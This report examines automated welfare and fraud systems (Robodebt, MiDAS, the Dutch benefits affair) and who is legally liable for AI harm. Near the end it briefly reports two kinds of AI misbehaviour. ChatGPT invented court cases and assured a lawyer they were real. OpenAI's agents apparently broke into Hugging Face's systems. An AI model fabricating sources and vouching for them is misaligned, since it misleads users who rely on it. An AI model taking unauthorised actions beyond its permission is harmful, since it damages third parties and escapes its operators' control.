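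Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in a 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Managers ignored her. The National Ombudsman also criticised the group's treatment that year. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law had always allowed the authority to reclaim smaller amounts.

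In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021, but he stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and became prime minister again. A week before the resignation, the public prosecutor had declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The prosecutor found no sign of criminal discrimination or extortion by officials, and considered the affair a matter for politics. Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000, but many have waited years for their actual losses to be assessed. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

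### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for overpayments and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over a period, here the weeks of a quarter. A man who earned $6,500 in six weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven, would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks and to have hidden that income while on benefits.

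MiDAS then sent him a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account he had stopped using. If he didn't answer within ten days, the system could find him guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. He had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times their value, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The state collected these debts by taking wages and tax refunds.

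The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee played some part. Altogether, about 44,000 findings were wrong. An earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings had put the error rate at 93%, the figure people usually quote. Lawyers for unemployed workers had complained to the US Department of Labor by 2015, and claimants sued that year.

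The state had refunded about $21 million by August 2017 and moved the head of the agency to another job. In *Cahoo v. SAS*, a federal lawsuit against officials and contractors, the appeals court ruled in 2019 that the officials could not have the case against them dismissed at that stage on the basis of qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. But in 2023, after the parties had gathered evidence, the same court ruled for the remaining defendants.

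Claimants did better against the state itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without the due process guaranteed by the state constitution. Michigan settled the case for $20 million three months later.

### How long each remedy took

The table counts from the start of Robodebt's manual version in July 2015, the introduction of the Dutch risk model in 2013, and the launch of MiDAS in October 2013.

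| Form of accountability | Australia | Netherlands | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment or compensation | Refunds announced after 5 years; large settlement after 11 | €30,000 scheme announced after nearly 8 years | Refunds within 4 years; settlement after 9 |
| Public inquiry | Royal Commission report after 8 years | Committee report after nearly 8 years | State auditor's reports within 3 years |
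| Resignation | No minister resigned over it | Whole government, after nearly 8 years | No elected official |
| Individual sanction | Conduct findings after 9 years, corruption findings after nearly 11; no prosecution | No prosecution | Agency head moved after 3 years; officials won in court |
| New law | Partial changes; no general law on automated decisions by April 2026 | Hardship rules for benefits after 7 years | Limits on automated fraud findings after about 4 years |

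The Dutch government's resignation achieved little by itself. The parents still had to wait for their money, and the prime minister kept his career. The Australian inquiry was slow, but it seems to have done more for victims because the evidence it found probably helped produce the second settlement.

Individual sanctions were the slowest and weakest form of accountability. Decisions in all three cases involved many people, but that doesn't fully explain the delay and weakness, because the Australian inquiries identified particular people who had misled others. By then, most of them had left the public service. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended allowing disciplinary findings against former officials and former heads of agencies. This would at least stop people from avoiding a finding by retiring, although a finding without a penalty may not deter much.

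### Would a human reviewer have prevented it?

The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm", and the older Australian process supports this. An officer who obtained the woman's pay records would have seen that she earned nothing after December. In Michigan, findings that involved an employee were wrong about half as often as those the computer made alone. That comparison probably overstates the employees' contribution somewhat, because a case may have reached them only if the claimant had replied and supplied more information.

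But people also applied the wrong rules. The manual version of Robodebt in 2015 used averaging when recipients didn't respond. In 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging, but over the next three financial years the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of debts. If Michigan's employees had handled all 40,195 automated cases with a 44% error rate, they would still have wrongly accused about 17,700 people.

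The tribunals are a harder test of the claim because their members were independent, legally trained and able to overturn decisions. Carney reached the right answer in March 2017, more than two and a half years before averaging ended. His ruling helped the person who had appealed, but first-instance decisions weren't published, so other recipients and even other tribunal members might not know about it. Before the government dropped its appeal against a similar ruling in 2018, an internal memo noted that an appeal would bring the question of legality into public view. The Dutch judges, by contrast, could have stopped the harsh reclaims for everyone, but for years they read the law as requiring those reclaims.

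So the claim is right only about a reviewer who had the pay records and the freedom to decide that there was no debt. Such reviews are slow. At 20,000 files a year, reviewing the 866,857 possible overpayments in the original Robodebt plan would have taken more than 43 years. The government could have hired more staff or pursued only the largest discrepancies, but either choice would have cut the savings it had promised. Stopping the harm for everyone also required someone who could act on a pattern of objections and suspend the whole scheme.

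### What carries over to AI

Robodebt and MiDAS based their debt and fraud findings on fixed rules that people had written, and did not learn from data. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* observes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as "extremely rigid". Only the Dutch model used machine learning, and people also wrote the all-or-nothing rule that ruined families.

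We can therefore learn little from these cases about the responsibility gap, which concerns harms that nobody could foresee. Simple arithmetic would have shown what averaging would do to a person who had lost her job halfway through the year. But the decisions that made the error so harmful could be made with any kind of software. For example, an agency that treats a failure to reply as an admission of guilt will wrong people who have moved house, whether a formula or a neural network flagged them.

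A learned model would probably make such errors harder to prove. Carney could compare a simple calculation with the words of a statute. If a model had given the woman a high score by combining 200 facts about her, a tribunal would have needed test results and expert help to find the error.

### The reforms by 2026

Michigan changed its law most directly. By the end of 2017, the agency could no longer find someone guilty of fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. An employee has to examine the facts and independently decide whether the person acted intentionally. The rule restores the missing human judgement, but the error rate was 44% even in cases that already involved employees, so it will protect claimants only if staff have the time and information to judge cases properly.

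The Netherlands softened the benefit rules in 2020, so that the tax authority can take hardship into account and reclaim only part of a payment. In December 2022 it launched a public register of government algorithms, but without a general legal duty to use it. In 2023 it gave the Data Protection Authority a new unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. A plan to pay childcare providers directly would spare parents most large reclaims, but by 2025 its start had been delayed to 2029. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

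Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people should be able to seek review and read a plain explanation of how a system works, and outside experts should be able to examine its rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such systems. Examining the rules could have exposed Robodebt very early, because the averaging formula was simple enough to check on paper. An agency using a learned model would also have to let outsiders test it, since they could tell little from the code alone about who gets a high score.

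The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023 and consulted on a legal framework a year later. In March 2026, after the corruption findings, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney called for stronger regulation of automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026). An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argued in April that "nothing has changed" on the framework and the audit body.

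Other reforms have progressed. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the NACC considers that the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet submissions and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in significant automated decisions. A recipient could then learn from the disclosure that software had calculated her debt, but not whether the calculation was lawful.

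Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms better protect individual rights and show some promise against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper structural causes. The opinion piece in The New Daily describes a more immediate problem with some newer automated assessments, where a tribunal reviewer who finds a decision wrong can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. If that is accurate, a person could win an appeal and still get the same result from the same software.

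## Who is legally liable when an AI system causes harm

The state was the obvious defendant for the victims of Robodebt and MiDAS. Someone injured by a private company's AI tool may be able to sue several parties, and has to prove something different against each.

Suppose a gardener shows a private skin clinic a dark patch on the sole of her foot. A nurse photographs it, and the clinic's software classifies it as harmless. A dermatologist on the clinic's staff confirms the result from the photograph without seeing her. Eight months later, another doctor finds that the patch is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and has spread. The gardener has dark skin, but the maker trained the software mostly on pictures of light skin. In the manual, the maker tells clinics not to use the software on the soles of the feet, where people with dark skin get a large share of their melanomas.

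The table shows the claims she might bring. The details vary between countries.

| Claim | Against | What she must prove | Where AI makes this harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The clinic | It was careless in choosing, checking or using the software, and this injured her | She may not know what a careful clinic would have found out about the software |
| Employer's liability | The clinic | One of its employees was careless at work | Perhaps only the software made a mistake |
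| Professional negligence | The dermatologist | He fell below the standard of a competent dermatologist | The profession may not agree on when to overrule the software |
| Product liability | The maker | The software was defective and this injured her | One wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, and the maker has the test results |
| Discrimination | The clinic | Its use of the software put people of her ethnic origin at a disadvantage | She sees only her own result |
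| Contract | The clinic | It broke a promise, such as an examination by a dermatologist | The contract may not mention software |

### Proving carelessness

The clinic would probably answer the negligence claim by pointing out that the software had regulatory approval and did well in tests. The gardener's best reply is that the manual excluded photographs like the one staff took of her foot. If the staff had read the manual, they took an obvious risk, and if nobody had read it, the clinic's defence is hardly stronger. Without that exclusion, she would need the software's error rate on dark skin, which the clinic may never have asked for.

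She also has to show that the carelessness made a difference. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. He lost his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. French courts, by contrast, can award compensation for a lost chance. If a dermatologist working without the software would probably have missed the melanoma too, the clinic can also argue that using it changed nothing.

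An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work even if it chose and trained them well. The law doesn't generally treat software as an employee. If the clinic dismissed the dermatologist and let the software send out results on its own, there might be no careless employee to base a claim on, although patients would be less safe. The gardener would then have to show that the clinic was careless to use the software this way. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed closing this gap by treating a company's algorithms like its employees when deciding whether the company is liable.

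The standard for the dermatologist is likely to change. While the software is new, a competent doctor should check its results closely. If it becomes clearly more accurate than doctors, a dermatologist may find it harder to defend wrongly overruling it than following it.

### Blaming the software

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot linked to a page that said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund him.

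In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 plus interest and fees. It handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts, but its reasoning would apply to any company that lets a chatbot answer customers.

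Courts have been just as unsympathetic to lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using AI for help, but lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. These two had also stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama considered fines inadequate and removed three lawyers from the case, although only one of them had used ChatGPT. The other two had let the filings go out under their names without checking the citations.

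These cases are easier than the gardener's because anyone can look up a court decision in a few minutes, while a dermatologist who re-examines a photograph may still not know whether the software is right.

In California, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. If the gardener sued in California, the clinic could not defend itself by saying that the software reached its own conclusion, but she would still have to prove that the clinic was careless.

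### A supplier that helps choose

Suppose the software misses 10% of melanomas on light skin and 30% on dark skin. The difference is serious, but at a clinic that sees ten melanomas on dark skin in a year, the software could miss only one by chance, so the gardener would need results from many clinics. EU law on racial discrimination helps her somewhat, because once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the clinic has to prove there was none. In a 2012 case about a rejected job applicant, Galina Meister, the CJEU held that she had no right to know who got the job, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to give any information.

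In the United States, Derek Mobley has sued Workday, which supplies hiring software to thousands of employers, for discrimination. He is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. American discrimination laws mainly cover employers, and Workday was not the employer. But in July 2024, Judge Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

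In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge distinguished Workday's hiring software from a spreadsheet, which only carries out an employer's instructions. She reasoned that treating software's decisions differently from people's could severely weaken discrimination law. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday had said that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

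The ruling matters most when a supplier can detect a pattern that no customer can. An employer with 50 applicants may never notice that older people do worse, but a supplier with a billion applications could test for it.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), this includes software that customers use over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

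The gardener has to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed melanoma doesn't prove a defect by itself. If the software misses 5% of melanomas and good dermatologists miss 10%, people can hardly be entitled to expect that it never misses one. Her stronger argument is that the software performs much worse on dark skin, or that it gives a confident answer about a foot when it should refuse to answer.

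To prove this, she needs the maker's tests. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within what is necessary and proportionate. The Directive then helps her with several presumptions, all of which the maker can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
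- It presumes that the defect caused the harm if there is a defect and the harm is typical of it.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and the gardener shows that what she can't prove is likely.

In *Product risks today*, Freshfields, a law firm that advises companies, objects to the last presumption. It expects courts to skip the normal taking of evidence by declaring a case too complex, and it considers "likely" a low standard. There is some risk that courts will do this in AI cases, because almost any model is hard to explain. According to the Directive's recitals, a claimant can even show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining the AI system's specific characteristics. But the maker can still run her photograph through the stored version of the software and show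 how it performs on similar cases, and is far better placed to do so than she is.

The clinic's carelessness doesn't reduce what the maker owes her, although her own fault could. The maker also can't use its terms of service to avoid liability to her. But it can use the *development risk defence* if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Like the responsibility gap, this defence leaves the injured person to bear a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Member states may depart from the defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that have opted to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

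The Directive is limited mainly by the kinds of harm it covers. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work at all. The joiner whose bank refused her a loan has no claim under it, because she lost only an opportunity. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* gives the similar example of bad career advice from a chatbot.

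### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states must have national laws implementing the Directive in place by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished this work. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

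At least four states were therefore ready before the deadline, and others may have finished in the final weeks. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, lists only two, omitting Lithuania and Germany. Ireland had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December, although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline.

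If the gardener's country is late in implementing the Directive, she generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. Her court must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Which rules apply also depends on when the software came onto the market. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so both sets of rules will be in use for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

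German law goes further than the Directive by letting courts order third parties to disclose evidence as well. This could help when a tool's maker built it on another firm's model and doesn't have that firm's records. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court won't presume a defect because of that refusal. The gardener might do better to sue the model's developer as well. The developer is also liable if the model was a defective component, and refusing to disclose evidence would count against it as a defendant.

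### What the withdrawn directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. To rely on this presumption, the claimant would generally have had to show that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage.

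The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) found no replacement under consideration in September 2026. The withdrawal matters most to people like the joiner, because the proposal covered any damage that national law compensates and so could have helped her sue the bank for a financial loss or for discrimination.

It might have helped the gardener less. Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision in which the AI had only given advice, on the theory that such harm is no harder to trace than any other. The clinic could have argued that this exclusion applied because the dermatologist made the decision. The experiments on automation bias cast doubt on that theory, since a person reading a medical image can miss a cancer they would otherwise have found when the software doesn't mark it.

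Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable in the same way as the makers of other products, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her point is a somewhat persuasive argument against adding more safety duties, but the AI Act gives an injured person no right to compensation, and authorities enforce it mainly with orders and fines.

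Italy has filled part of the gap itself. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts order disclosure of an AI system's logs and of information about human oversight. If the AI Act was breached, the court presumes that the breach caused the harm. This presumption will matter more once the Act's main duties for high-risk systems apply. The decree also makes it a crime for a professional deployer to intentionally omit required human oversight of a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety.

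### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

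Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. The same defence had worked in an earlier trial in which the driver had been drinking, but Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that the victims here were bystanders. The judge let the main claims about Autopilot's design go to a jury. One issue was whether the design was defective because Autopilot let drivers use it in unsafe conditions and did too little to check their attention. Another, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, was whether Tesla's marketing overstated what the system could safely do.

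In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Compensation for the victims' losses totaled about $129 million. Under Florida law, a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million of that. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

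Under the EU's new Directive, Tesla would have been liable to the victims for the whole $129 million despite McGee's fault, and could then have tried to recover part of it from him. But the Directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would have paid less in total.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla claims that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, punitive damages would fall to $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, the total would not change.

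Tesla has appealed, and in November was still asking the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The company says McGee's recklessness caused the crash. The victims' side replies that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both can be partly right, because a driver who looks for his phone at 62 mph is plainly careless, but a company that sells a system that makes drivers less attentive should expect some of them to do this.

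### How scope and review shift liability

The verdict shows why a maker can't always rely on its instructions. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive, but the jury still held it partly responsible when an inattentive driver crashed. Similarly, the skin clinic went outside the manual by using the software on a foot, which makes its own position much worse but doesn't necessarily clear the maker. Courts applying the new Directive must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and people who photograph moles all day will eventually photograph a foot. At very little cost, the maker could have had the software prompt users for the body part shown and refuse to assess soles.

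If the clinic had retrained the software on its own photographs of feet, it might have become a manufacturer. Under the Directive, someone becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service.

Warnings can shift liability toward either the user or the maker. If the maker had told the clinic in March that the software was missing melanomas on dark skin, and the clinic kept using it unchanged, the clinic's negligence would be much easier to prove. The maker would still have to explain why it sent only a warning, since it can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If other clinics had reported missed melanomas and the maker ignored the reports, an American jury might well award punitive damages. Tesla had received a similar warning in 2017, when the NTSB responded to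 an earlier fatal crash by recommending that carmakers, including Tesla, limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for.

Suppose the clinic requires its dermatologist to confirm 300 photographs in a seven-hour day, which leaves 84 seconds for each, and gives him no way to call patients in. He may still be careless if he approves a picture of a foot when he knows that the manual forbids it. But he can fairly say that no competent doctor could have examined the gardener properly under those conditions. The case then depends mainly on the conduct of the clinic, which set them. The maker's position is also weaker if it relied on a doctor's check as its main safeguard while advertising how many pictures one doctor could confirm in a day.

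A real review can also reduce liability. If the dermatologist had examined her foot himself, recorded his reasons and asked her to return in six weeks, his mistake might have been reasonable, and her negligence claims against him and the clinic could fail. She would then depend mostly on her claim against the maker.

### Strict liability or fault

Suppose clinics use the software on a million photographs a year, and it causes 20 late diagnoses that cost patients an average of €500,000 each, or €10 million altogether. Better training data would cost €4 million a year and halve the number of late diagnoses. Under a fault rule, the maker should buy the data, because it costs less than the €5 million of harm it prevents. But if the maker doesn't, an injured patient has to find out that it could have and prove it. Once the maker has bought the data, it owes nothing to the ten patients who are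 still injured.

Under *strict liability* (liability without fault), the maker has a reason to buy the data even if no one could prove that it should have. It also pays for the remaining €5 million of harm, which adds €5 to the cost of each photograph. This seems fairer to the ten patients, since everyone who benefits from the software shares the cost of its mistakes.

The best argument against it is that the maker pays for the harm its software causes but receives only part of the value of the good it does. The same software might find 100 melanomas a year that dermatologists would have missed. If the extra €5 led clinics to stop using it, more patients would die. Clinics are unlikely to stop over €5 on a €100 appointment, but a free chatbot could not keep operating with a charge of €5 per conversation.

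The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups make a broader version of this argument, saying they fear the Tesla verdict will stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of lawyers for injured people replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Which effect is stronger depends on the product, and a single verdict can't settle it.

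Germany had a similar dispute before it passed its law. At a parliamentary hearing in April 2026, summarised in Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the chambers of industry warned that the rules could make products more expensive and called for better protection of trade secrets. The consumer federation wanted claimants to have a right to evidence before they sue. It also said the state should not pay for compensation schemes if they became necessary. Parliament later asked the government to examine a privately funded compensation scheme.

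### Whether insurers will pay

A right to compensation is worth little if the maker of the AI system is bankrupt. Insurance can solve this problem, and insurers that charge more to cover badly tested software also give the software's maker a reason to improve it.

AI is difficult to insure because one fault can affect every customer at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a €1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year and will almost never get more than 20. But if all the clinics use the same model, and it has a 1% chance a year of developing a fault that harms a patient at each of them, the insurer may go decades without a claim and then owe €1 billion. Claims average €10 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive owing €1 billion at once.

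Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general business policies. The exclusions might not apply to software that only sorts photographs, so coverage depends on the wording of each policy. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Germany's new product liability law could also leave gaps in existing business policies, according to AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Italy's decree lets an injured person sue the insurer directly within the limits of the policy, and requires the party they blame to tell them within 30 days whether it has insurance.

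Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that insurance also affects whether customers can trust a provider's claim of human oversight. Customers can't tell from a finished report whether a competent person could have corrected it. A provider could show that it has such people by promising a large payment if the work fails. But if customers could prove only half of the failures, the payment would have to be twice the loss to compensate them on average. Some courts refuse to enforce payments above the actual loss, and a provider without insurance may be unable to pay. The argument uses a theoretical model with assumed figures, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the need to preserve human oversight as a reason to enforce a larger payment.

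### AI agents

Contracts raise the most immediate questions about AI agents. American law has long accepted that automated systems can form contracts without a person reviewing the terms. If a buyer tells an agent to order one van and it orders three, she may well have to pay for all three, unless the seller should have noticed the mistake. She could try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but its terms may exclude this. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The new Directive wouldn't help, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand strictly liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

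The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face against OpenAI after the break-in of July 2026 either. Only natural persons can claim under it, and a manufacturer isn't liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service in the EU. Hugging Face would have to rely on other law, such as negligence or laws against unauthorised access, and might have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen what its agents did. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a European liability law that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

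An AI agent can't pay damages, and common law doesn't recognise a computer program as an agent in the legal sense, so a court has to decide which of the people and companies involved are liable. This is harder when the developer trained the model, another company gave it tools, and the customer set its task. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each of these parties to know what the others know. For the customer who ended up with three vans, the practical questions are whether the supplier kept a record of her instructions and whether she could have set a spending limit.
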